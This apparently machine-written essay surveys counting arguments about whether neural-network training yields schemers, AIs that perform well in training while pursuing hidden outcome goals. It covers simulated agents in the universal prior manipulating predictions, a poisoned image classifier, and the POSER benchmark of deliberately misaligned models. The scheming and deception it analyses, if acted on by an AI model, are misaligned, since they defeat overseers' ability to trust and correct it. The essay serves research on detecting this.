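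The one-megabyte file is a simple example of fixed size. Every setting of its bits has the same length, but short programs still have more versions because they leave more bits free. The example doesn't fix the running time, however, and it assumes that a network has something like free bits, which would be parameters that could change without affecting the output. Experiments can investigate whether simple functions leave more parameters free in this way.

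Belrose would rather start from theories of actual networks. One, the neural network Gaussian process, treats a very wide network with random weights as a probability distribution over functions. Another, the neural tangent kernel, approximates how training changes such a network. Researchers have also rigorously studied spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Hubinger said he would welcome a counting argument based on such a Gaussian process, but thought it would be hard to connect these low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose replied that she had never seen anyone make such an argument.

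Turner questioned whether the formalism added anything. He thought it restated informal assumptions, such as that a network divides into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, in symbols that made them harder to criticize. Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof-checker, which can find errors in reasoning even if the premises are false. The formalism does expose the error in the line example, but it can't supply the lengths of a network's possible goals, on which the odds depend.

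### Which space Hubinger was counting in

Turner told Hubinger that a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had attributed the failed prediction to counting functions instead of parameterizations (settings of a network's weights). Hubinger called this explanation much more correct. He said that the counting arguments he likes "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions", and that a counting argument over functions doesn't work.

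Turner asked how that could be true when Hubinger had said there was only one saint, the model Hubinger calls a Christ. Like Greenblatt, he objected that many settings of the weights would give the same saint, and he thought there were infinitely many such settings. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a high level in a talk. He added that there would be countably many saints if one counted infinite strings of bits, and finitely many under the priors he prefers, which limit computation.

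Elsewhere in the discussion, Hubinger said that he usually thinks of the argument as being about infinite bit strings, and also that one should count algorithms. These spaces differ, because an algorithm is a more abstract description that many different networks could implement. Belrose doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network is running.

The 2022 talk gives some support to both sides. When someone in the audience asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters, Hubinger said he usually meant either the weight space or the space of functions over all inputs. He acknowledged that several parameter settings can implement the same function but thought the correspondence was close to one-to-one. So he knew about the distinction but did not think it mattered much for the argument. The overfitting parody suggests that it can matter a lot, since the table's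 two ways of counting gave opposite answers.

Hubinger also claimed that the count in Belrose and Pope's essay corresponds to no well-defined mathematical object. Turner answered that it is easy to define the set of functions that a network can represent and that fit the training data. For the addition problems, the full set of functions is also finite, so weighting them all equally is well defined, but the problem is that equal weights predict memorization.

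In his memo, Turner doubted that the count could have been about parameters. If it was about the universal prior instead, he considered it weaker than a count of functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. He invited defenders to publish a better version of the argument and said he would consider the case closed until they did.

Ryan Greenblatt found the step that introduces b confusing and offered a revised explanation, which Hubinger endorsed as equivalent to his own. After reading it, Turner suspected that Hubinger was making a pure simplicity argument, with no counting in it, and adding an empirical claim that the length of a goal's description predicts how likely SGD is to find it. The invented numbers above suggest that counting does contribute, because outcome goals are more likely there only when one adds up all 2^30 of them. But the argument still depends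 on the empirical claim Turner identified, because the sum is over programs written on a tape by coin flips, and only that claim connects it to training.

Hubinger and Belrose agree more than the tone of their discussion suggests. Hubinger is willing in principle to count over actual parameters. Belrose accepts a version that weights parameters by the distribution from which developers draw their initial values, though she wouldn't call it a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference. Neither estimated how much of that distribution leads to scheming.

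### Agents inside the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that an ideal predictor using the universal prior would give substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents with their own aims. Such a predictor considers every program that could be generating its data, weights each by 2^−length and discards those that contradict what it has seen. The argument for this worrying conclusion does not involve SGD.

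Some short programs simulate entire universes from simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. Such beings could work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make an easily located part of their universe display the same data those people see. The program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would predict correctly for a long time, until a false prediction would benefit the beings and they changed the display.

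Such an elaborate hypothesis can still get more weight than the honest one, because the honest hypothesis also has to specify a universe and the place in it where the predictor's data come from. Suppose, with invented figures, that specifying either universe takes 200 bits and that locating a particular camera in ours takes another 300. The other beings can choose a place that takes only 50 bits to specify. If singling out the predictor they want to influence takes 150 more, their hypothesis takes 400 bits in total and the honest one takes 500, so theirs gets 2^100 times the weight.

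Belrose and Pope think this argument inspired the current literature on scheming. A commenter disagreed, saying that concerns about scheming are older and that arguments about trained networks never involve life evolving inside a full simulation. Belrose accepted that the universal prior might lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to model deep learning with it. She also called Hubinger's count a repackaging of Christiano's argument, which Hubinger denied. His calculation with l, a and b does seem separate, since it needs only a penalty for length and a goal that can vary independently of the other machinery.

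### Acting only where the likely models agree

Even if such hypotheses have a lot of weight, a predictor need not act on them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an ideal learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a person, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. The learner starts with a prior over models of the demonstrator and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

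1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all models ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They may add up to less than one, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to act.

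If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the lowest values are 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 0.9, so the learner asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. Adding a third model that gives 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the values to 0.1 and 0.3, and the learner asks with probability 0.6. A model with its own aims can make the learner ask more often, but it can't make the learner likely to take an action to which the true model gives a low probability.

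The main theorem is that an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout remains unlikely with the imitator. Suppose the true model is among those the imitator keeps. The imitator then chooses any action with at most the demonstrator's probability, p. If it asks for help with probability q, the demonstrator may add up to q × p, so the total is at most (1 + q) × p. Ten steps with q = 0.1 and no other requests could multiply an event's probability by at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A one-in-a-million accident would then have a chance of at most about 2.6 in a million. Over an unlimited run, this factor can keep growing and the guarantee is looser, but Cohen and his co-authors also prove that requests for help become rare.

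The guarantee requires the true model to have some positive prior weight w. The chance that the learner ever drops this model is at most α/w. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe and we want that chance to be at most 1 percent, α can be at most about 8 × 10^−33. The learner may then have to consult a vast number of very improbable models, and it may need a lot of help before they agree. But the guarantee depends on the weight of the true model, not on how many models have other aims.

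A network trained only to predict text does not work this way. In a discussion of the result, Hubinger compared SGD to a procedure that picks the single most probable model. If a schemer has more prior weight than the true model and makes the same predictions in training, this procedure picks the schemer, even though the true model is among the candidates. Another researcher suggested training several networks from different random starting points and acting only where they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to behave very similarly. If they were all schemers, they might agree on the same harmful action.

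## Networks sampled at random until they fit the data

Even if networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, as Hubinger says, we still need to know what kind of network that training produces. One thought experiment is to draw all of a network's weights at random, discard the network if it doesn't fit the training data, and repeat. The networks that remain are a sample from the Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of initial weights as the prior. We could then ask what they do on inputs outside the training data, and whether SGD finds networks of the same kind.

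Researchers have sampled small classifiers at random until they found ones that fit the data, but they have not done this with networks that have goals. In 2023, Pope used the same idea to argue that more weight settings produce honest networks than schemers.

### The network that draws a llama

Pope's reply to Carlsmith's report starts with a counting argument about image generators whose conclusion nobody believes. In this argument, training should produce a network that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws the picture the user asked for, because there are very many possible llamas and only one network that goes straight to the picture. Pope answers that many settings of the weights give the direct network. If it doesn't need its early layers, they can contain almost anything, and random weights far outnumber weights that draw llamas.

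Suppose the spare layers hold 1,000 bits of weights, and drawing one particular llama fixes 600 of them. That leaves 2^400 settings that draw that llama. With 2^100 different llamas, at most 2^500 settings draw any llama at all. If the later layers ignore the spare ones, the direct network can use all 2^1,000 settings. Adding more kinds of llama can never make the llama-drawing settings outnumber these, because every setting that draws a llama is also one of the 2^1,000.

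Pope thinks scheming works the same way. A schemer has some goal, reasons that doing well in training would serve it, works out how to do well, and does so. A direct network needs only the last two steps. The first two steps require circuits that fix weights the direct network could leave free. A schemer could have many different goals, which offsets some of this lost freedom, but Pope expects it to offset only a small part.

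One weakness of the comparison is that deleting the llama circuit wouldn't change the final picture, but deleting a schemer's goal would remove its reason to predict well. Hubinger replied along these lines, and repeated his argument that a schemer can work out from a simpler goal what training rewards, instead of storing a detailed specification of it. Pope answered that working this out also takes circuits. A short program can run for a long time without getting longer, but a network needs weights for each computation it performs. Hubinger agreed, but said it doesn't follow that storing the answer takes fewer weights than computing it.

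For a network trained only to predict text, Pope's side looks stronger. A schemer avoids storing the prediction goal, but Hubinger and his co-authors consider that goal short to specify. In the invented example earlier, outcome goals together outweighed the prediction goal by 1,024 to one. If reasoning from an outcome goal to the decision to predict fixes 30 bits of weights that an honest predictor can leave free, the odds become 2^10 × 2^−30, or about one to a million. If the network already has planning machinery for predicting people, and a schemer needs only 5 extra bits to connect its goal to that machinery, outcome goals are still ahead by 32 to one. The argument therefore depends on how many extra bits a schemer's reasoning needs, which nobody has measured.

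Pope also expects networks to prefer short computations to long ones. Suppose a problem can be solved by one circuit eight layers deep or by two separate circuits of four layers each, with the same number of weights. In a 12-layer network, the long circuit can start at any of five layers. Each short circuit can start at any of nine, so the pair can be placed in 9 × 9 = 81 ways. The shallow solution therefore has about 16 times as many weight settings, an advantage of four bits. This would count against a schemer if its reasoning has to happen one step after another.

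Carlsmith saw Pope's argument as a version of his own point about the disadvantage of extra reasoning. He thought treating it as a counting argument against schemers might be useful.

### A network with 5,832 settings

A very small network shows how unevenly parameter settings can be divided among functions. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each unit multiplies its two inputs by weights of −1, 0 or 1, adds a bias of −½ or ½, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 settings for each unit and 18^3 = 5,832 for the network.

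Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions. The network can compute all of them, but some have far more settings than others:

| Function | Settings for each | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 2,100 | 36.0% |
| OR; its opposite | 168 | 2.9% |
| "One particular input is on and the other is off" (two versions); their opposites | 162 | 2.8% |
| Copy one input (two versions); their opposites | 150 | 2.6% |
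| AND; its opposite | 18 | 0.3% |
| "The inputs differ" (XOR); its opposite | 6 | 0.1% |

Two of the 16 functions account for 72 percent of the settings. A constant function is 350 times as common as XOR because many settings make a unit's output independent of its inputs, while few combine two units into XOR.

Now suppose the training data cover three of the four input combinations. Two 0s give 0, and a 0 and a 1 give 1 in either order. Only OR and XOR fit these data. Counting functions makes the two equally likely, but 168 of the 174 settings that fit compute OR. If we draw settings at random and keep those that fit, about 97 percent of them will output 1 when both inputs are 1, as OR does. They generalize well only if the right function is OR.

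The toy network also illustrates Pope's point. When the output unit gives the second hidden unit a weight of zero, the network computes the same function under all 18 settings of that hidden unit. Only one of the 18 makes the unit compute OR, so requiring this extra computation rules out the other 17.

The shares depend on how the network is built. AND is much rarer than OR here only because a single unit with these biases can compute OR but not AND. Allowing a bias of −1½ would change that. So a count of settings depends on choices too, though developers have actually made those choices.

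### The bias of the parameter-function map

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function that the network computes with those weights. The term comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

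The frequencies closely followed a simple rule, in which the function of rank r has a probability of about

1 / (r × ln 2^128) = 1 / (88.7 × r)

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1.1 percent. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. If the rule holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the most common 10^19 functions, about one in every 3 × 10^19, take up half of parameter space. Drawing the weights from different distributions made little difference.

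The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression method could describe their list of 128 outputs briefly. The theory behind the paper predicts this as an upper limit:

probability of a function ≤ 2^(−a × complexity + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. A complicated function can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare, as AND is in the toy network. The preference also helps only if the target is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complicated target functions, it generalized badly.

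This result gives Hubinger some support. He needed a reason to think that something like his coin-flip weighting applies to actual networks, and the random settings of a real network do favour short descriptions. But these are descriptions of the network's outputs, and a schemer's outputs on ordinary text are as simple as an honest predictor's.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

SGD could have a strong bias of its own, in which case the bias of random networks would be weak evidence about trained ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tests this for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 images to distinguish even handwritten digits from odd ones. Mingard and his colleagues treated the network's answers on 100 new images as its function. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of answers. More than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only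 about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer.

They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and recorded the function it learned each time. They then estimated how often each function would appear among networks with random weights that fit the training images. Sampling random weights until they fit all 10,000 images was infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, the approximation for very wide networks that Belrose recommended to Hubinger.

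The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions, out of 10^30, made up 90 percent of the probability for each method. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random sample. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Mingard and his colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers and with pictures of clothing, and looser agreement with a network that classified film reviews. They conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason these networks generalize.

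Treating a network's answers on 100 images as its function makes the experiment possible, but it limits what the result can show about goals. Two networks that agree on those 100 images count as the same function, even if they would disagree about every other image. If someone ran the same experiment on text, a schemer and an honest predictor that gave the same answers on the test would count as one function. SGD could match random sampling perfectly on such a test and still produce schemers at a quite different rate.

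### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues avoided the Gaussian approximation in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023) by drawing networks at random and keeping those that classified every training image correctly, a method they called "guess and check". It works only with very few images, because random guesses label 16 images in two classes correctly about once in 65,536 tries. At that rate, 2,000 successes would take about 130 million guesses. For 10,000 images, the chance would be one in 2^10,000.

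They reported that networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, when both had a similar loss after their weights were rescaled. They concluded that solutions that generalize well occupy much more of parameter space than those that don't, and that SGD's bias toward some of them is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced part of this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, a wider range than usual. A network with large weights produces large outputs, so its loss becomes tiny as soon as it classifies every image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving the network.

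Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by random sampling, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on new images and random sampling 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 percent, while random sampling stayed about the same, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class this kind of network outputs. In another test, they used SGD to further train randomly sampled networks that already fit all the training images, and almost every one improved. So in this setting, most of the networks that fit the data are mediocre, and SGD reaches better ones that occupy a small part of the space.

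They also varied the size of the networks to separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. If changing the size affects random sampling and SGD alike, the effect comes from the architecture, but if it affects only SGD, the effect comes from the optimizer.

- **Wider networks.** SGD did better as the layers became wider. Random sampling hardly changed, and neither did the share of random networks that fit the data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found networks that left more distance between the training images and the boundary dividing the two classes.
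- **Deeper networks.** Random sampling did worse as they added layers, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same. They attribute this harm to the architecture.

The finding about depth may not hold in general. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured how much parameter space a small network devotes to each combination of training loss and test accuracy on a spiral dataset. At very low training loss, the test accuracy that took up the most volume was very high, and it rose with depth. Peleg and Hein themselves expect depth to help when there is enough data.

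The amount of data may also explain why they found a clear advantage for SGD and Mingard and his colleagues did not, though the two experiments differ in other ways. With 10,000 images, the data and the parameter-function map together leave only a few likely functions. Many different functions remain with 16 images, so SGD's own bias has more influence on which one the network learns.

More text can't separate two networks that make the same predictions, so the choice between a prediction goal and an outcome goal resembles the case with few images. If that is right, the close agreement Mingard and his colleagues found is weak evidence about goals, and SGD could favour either kind for reasons that counting random networks would not reveal.

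SGD also misses good solutions that exist. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network, when trained on 400 images, could fit them all and generalize well. Those weights would also have fit a smaller set of the same images, but training on a small set didn't find them. Similarly, Turner pointed out in the discussion of Pope's reply that a small network trained to copy a larger one's probabilities reaches a substantially lower loss than it does when trained to convergence on the original data. The existence of a low-loss schemer or a low-loss honest predictor is therefore weak evidence that training would reach it.

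### A theorem about random networks

More recent theory gives a reason why random networks that fit the data can generalize without any help from SGD. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, imagine choosing uniformly among all the weight settings of a large network that fit the training data. They assume that a smaller network could compute the correct answers. If the small network has w units per layer and d layers, and the large one has W units per layer and D layers, then with high probability the share of new examples that the random network gets wrong is at most about

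w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out constants and logarithms.

The proof shows that each small network that fits the data corresponds to a large volume of big networks that do nearly the same thing. A big network can contain a copy of the small one, and its remaining weights can take many values as long as they barely affect the copy's output. These weights resemble the free bits after a short program in Hubinger's file and the spare layers in Pope's example. Earlier proofs for deep networks restricted each weight to a fixed list of values. Here the weights can vary continuously, so the copy must also keep working when its own weights change slightly.

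Suppose the small network has 10 units in each of 3 layers, and the large one has 1,000 units in each of 10. The product is then 10 × 3 × 1,000 × 10 = 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, but the random network starts to generalize once there are many more than 300,000 examples, so it can need far fewer examples than it has weights. A version of the theorem allows m of the training labels to be wrong. The product then becomes W × (w × D + m) × d, so 100 wrong labels would double it to 600,000.

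The theorem lends some support to Pope's argument. It guarantees more volume to a smaller network that fits the data than to a larger one, so any extra machinery reduces the guaranteed volume. But that volume is only a minimum, and the theorem sets no upper limit on how much schemers could take up.

It also applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. A network whose error is at most one in a million may still do anything on inputs rarer than that, including one that a schemer is waiting for.

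### Two transformers with the same answers

Most of these experiments used older kinds of network. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 parameters. The transformer's task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 67. The training set contained 2,244 of the 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible problems.

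They trained one network with AdamW, a common variant of SGD. They obtained the other with a sampling method that explores parameter space and estimates how much of it belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. From the states with the largest volume for their training loss, they picked one that solved every test problem. The AdamW network did too, and its weights had the same overall size.

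The networks differed when Zhang and colleagues trained them further. They added 500 new problems with random answers to the original 2,244 and trained each network on the combined set until it had memorized the new ones. Accuracy on the original test problems fell to about 75 percent for the AdamW network and 95 percent for the sampled one. When the new answers instead followed their own rule, the remainder of x² + y after division by 37, accuracy on the original test problems was about 84 percent and over 98 percent, respectively.

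The weights differed too. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. In one of the attention matrices, which help determine what information the network combines, the effective rank was 2.2 for the AdamW network and 96.8 for the sampled one. The AdamW network apparently did the same task in a much more compact way.

The comparison covers only one network of each kind, although each went through the further training ten times. The AdamW network also had a somewhat lower training loss, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Still, it shows that two transformers can give the same answer to every problem in a task but compute those answers differently, and that an optimizer and random sampling may find different ways of computing them.

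Neither the two networks nor the classifiers in the other experiments have anything that resembles a goal. But the difference between a prediction goal and an outcome goal would also be internal, and would not show in the answers.

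## How much parameter space a trained network occupies

Sampling networks at random becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen training examples, so nobody could find a language model that way. But researchers can estimate how much of the parameter space around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour. From this they can tell roughly how likely random sampling would have been to find such a network.

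### From a count to a volume

The number of weight settings in a region depends on how finely a computer stores the weights, but the region's share of all settings barely changes. For example, suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and the settings that predict well fill a rectangle 0.2 wide and 0.3 high. If the computer stores weights in steps of 0.001, there are about 4 million settings in all and about 60,000 in the rectangle, or 1.5 percent. Steps of 0.0001 multiply both numbers by about 100, so the share stays at 1.5 percent. This share is the area of the rectangle divided by the area of the square that contains all the settings. With more weights, it is a ratio of volumes. If developers draw initial weights from a bell curve, each part of the volume counts in proportion to the height of the curve there.

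A counting argument compares kinds of network, so it needs the volume of a whole class. Each network with an outcome goal might occupy very little space, but there could be enough of them to fill more space than all the networks with prediction goals. Scherlis and Belrose show how such volumes enter the odds. For two classes A and B with equally low loss,

odds of A to B after training = (volume of A / volume of B) × (average density in A / average density in B)

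The density at a setting is the probability that training ends there divided by the probability that the initial draw started there. Before training it is 1 everywhere, so the odds equal the ratio of volumes. If training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the density would depend only on the prior and the loss, and the second ratio would again be 1. EleutherAI, the research organization where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, uses "basin volume hypothesis" for the idea that the ratio of volumes roughly determines the odds.

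### Measuring a region with millions of dimensions

Scherlis and Belrose call the trained weights the anchor. The region around the anchor contains every setting of the weights that a straight line from the anchor reaches before the network's predictions change too much. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over inputs that were not in the training data. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats. If the anchor gives two tokens a probability of 50 percent each, a network at the cutoff might give them 57 and 43 percent.

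The training loss is an alternative to the KL divergence, but the KL divergence is stricter. It is also always zero at the anchor, so it works even for networks that have not reached a minimum of the loss.

The basic method, which extends the one Huang and colleagues used, has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction from the anchor.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff.
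3. Repeat this for many directions and average r^N, where N is the number of weights.
4. Multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

Some regions are infinite. In a set of handwritten digit images, for example, certain pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each part of the region by the bell curve from which developers draw the initial weights. The result, which they call the local volume, is the probability that a random draw lands in the region.

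The average in step 3 is correct in principle, but almost any real sample gives a far smaller number. For example, a million-dimensional ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 from its center along half its axes and 100 along the other half has 100^500,000, or 10^1,000,000, times the volume of a ball of radius 1. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so the short ones limit how far the ellipsoid extends in that direction. Nearly every measured distance is about 1.41, which gives an estimate of about 10^150,000. The estimate is too low because most of the volume lies in directions that a random sample almost never includes.

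Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling the longer directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They guess which directions are long from figures that the optimizer Adam already keeps on how strongly the loss responds to each weight. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid, an ideal correction would give its exact volume from a single measurement.

The remaining errors are almost all underestimates. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so the larger of two estimates is nearly always the better one, and each is in effect a lower bound. It is not known how far the best estimates fall short. Scherlis and Belrose were surprised that, on their smallest network, correcting with the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped while correcting with only its diagonal helped a lot, and they could not fully explain why.

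### Volume during training, and in a poisoned network

"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" measures three kinds of network: a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier called ConvNeXt with 3.4 million, and the 31-million-parameter member of Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained for research. For the language model, the paper compares predictions on 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens. It estimates that the probability of drawing the language model at random is about one in 10^360,000,000.

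That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. An ordinary computer file needs only 32 bits per weight to store the network exactly. The estimate may be this high because the volume is a lower bound, or because trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initial bell curve, where probability is low.

The language model's local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept shrinking smoothly. One would expect this if a network that has learned more needs more of its weights to be right.

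For the image classifier, Scherlis and Belrose used the poisoning method of Huang and colleagues, which trains a network to do badly on new images while still fitting the training images. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training, when the poison was mainly slowing its learning. At around 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below that of the ordinary network. The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved the same, so local volume can distinguish networks that their outputs on those images do not.

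This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare goals, but both estimates are lower bounds, so the gap between them could be wrong if one bound is much looser than the other. For this reason, Scherlis and Belrose also reported uncorrected estimates, which put the two networks in the same order.

EleutherAI later tested local volume more directly on POSER, a benchmark of language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be either aligned or misaligned. EleutherAI expected a model engaged in strategic reasoning to be more sensitive to noise in its weights, but the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive on average, and the measure distinguished the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the models' activations instead of their weights did distinguish them. Local volume also performed worse than chance at detecting unusual inputs. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue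 this line of work.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns how the volume changes as the standard gets stricter. Let e be the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds the loss at the solution. Near the solution, the volume of settings with excess loss below e shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ e^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. There is also a logarithmic factor, which matters less.

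With a single weight w and an excess loss of w², the values of w that keep the excess loss below e lie between −√e and √e, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, they lie between −e^(1/4) and e^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At e = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. At e = 0.00000001, the widths are 0.0002 and 0.02. The flatter solution's interval is 10 times as wide as the other in the first case and 100 times as wide in the second, and the ratio keeps growing as e falls.

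If every weight in a model matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. λ is smaller for neural networks because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect, as when the toy network's output unit did not depend on a hidden unit. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) presents the local version of λ, which describes a small ball around one minimum of the loss. A smooth change of coordinates does not affect this local λ, although it can change volumes by stretching part of parameter space.

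Scherlis and Belrose found no sign of such redundancy in the Pythia model. As they lowered the cutoff, the local volume fell as if λ were half the number of weights. They attribute this to their use of the KL divergence or the bell curve. The sampling may also contribute, because almost every random direction runs at least partly along a steep axis. The KL divergence then rises like w² in that direction even if most axes are flat.

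### What a difference of ten is worth

The learning coefficient affects what an exact Bayesian learner believes. Such a learner multiplies the weight of each setting by e^(−n × excess loss), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and n is the number of examples. A setting with an excess loss of 1/n keeps 37 percent of its weight, while one with 20/n keeps almost none. The total weight near a solution is therefore roughly the volume with excess loss below 1/n, which is proportional to n^−λ. For two solutions with the same loss,

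odds of A to B = n^(λ_B − λ_A)

*Patterning* (2026) describes this preference for the smaller coefficient as "internal model selection". With 15 trillion examples and a difference of 10,

(1.5 × 10^13)^10 = 1.5^10 × 10^130 ≈ 5.8 × 10^131

or about 10^132 to one. A difference of only 2.3 would be enough to offset the 2^100 schemers that Carlsmith imagined for every non-schemer.

A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight, however much data there is. But a difference in learning coefficients matters more as the data grow, because more data require the network's parameters to be more precise.

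The calculation assumes that the posterior is exact, that the two losses are equal and that the examples are independent. Equal loss is a strict condition, since a gap of about 2 × 10^−11 nats per token would cancel the whole advantage. The tokens in a text are plainly not independent. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, suggest treating each context window, the stretch of text a network sees at once, as one example. With windows of 2,048 tokens, 15 trillion tokens become 7.3 billion examples, and the odds become about 10^99 to one. The per-token and per-window odds differ by a constant factor of 2,048^10. Because the formula leaves out constant factors, it is a better guide to how the odds grow with the number of examples than to their actual size.

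Even if the formula is right, it favours whichever solution constrains the weights least, which may not be the one people want. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. The theory would help with questions about goals only if someone showed that one kind of goal has the smaller coefficient.

### Learning coefficients in language models

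Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their method lets the weights wander near their trained values by combining gradient steps with random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering.

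As a check, they rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until its loss rose by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher estimated coefficient tolerated less rounding, as the theory predicts. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimate. The estimates therefore seem to track how much of its weights' precision a network uses.

The estimated learning coefficients were in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic for models of this size. In singular learning theory, describing a solution takes about λ × log₂ n bits, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A coefficient of 300 and 15 trillion examples give 13,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes, which is less than any language model stores. Scherlis and Belrose's figure for one of the smallest Pythia models was 1.2 billion bits,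 about 90,000 times as much. The two methods define the region differently, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of them is badly wrong about absolute sizes.

One reason may be that the weights move too far from the solution. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so by the formula above an estimate of 100 means the average loss rose by 3.3 nats per token, whereas the learning coefficient concerns excess losses close to zero. Less noise would keep the weights closer to the solution, but the researchers found that the theoretically correct setting makes the estimates unstable.

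Researchers have little to check the estimates against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the kinds of model whose exact values are known, all much simpler than transformers, and notes that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge. Urdshals and colleagues mostly compare one model with itself at different stages of training, hoping that the errors stay about the same. Comparing two networks with different goals would require a similar assumption, that the errors are about the same for both networks.

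### Volume and program length

Hubinger's count gives short programs more weight because they leave more bits free. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) gives a similar result for volumes. Take a reference network that predicts well, and consider all the weight settings whose log-probabilities match its own to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. For a Bayesian learner that starts with uniform weights, Bushnaq proves roughly that

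learner's total loss ≤ reference network's total loss + n × ε + log₂(total volume / matching volume)

The proof includes only the matching settings in the learner's average, so it can only overstate the learner's loss. The last term plays the same role as program length in the universal prior. If the matching settings fill 2^−1,000 of the space, the learner's loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than the reference network's, apart from the tolerance. Bushnaq proves this for binary labels but expects it to hold for next-token prediction too.

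The result does not require independent examples, so it applies even when new inputs differ from the training data. The matching settings must give the same outputs as the reference network on every input, whereas singular learning theory averages over the training distribution. An honest predictor and a scheming one would therefore not match, even if they gave the same outputs on all ordinary text.

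This bound offers limited reassurance, because a schemer might need only a few mistakes. A learner that may lose 1,000 bits more than the reference network could give the right token 1/1,024 of the reference network's probability at 100 places, losing an extra 10 bits each time. The bound limits how many such mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them.

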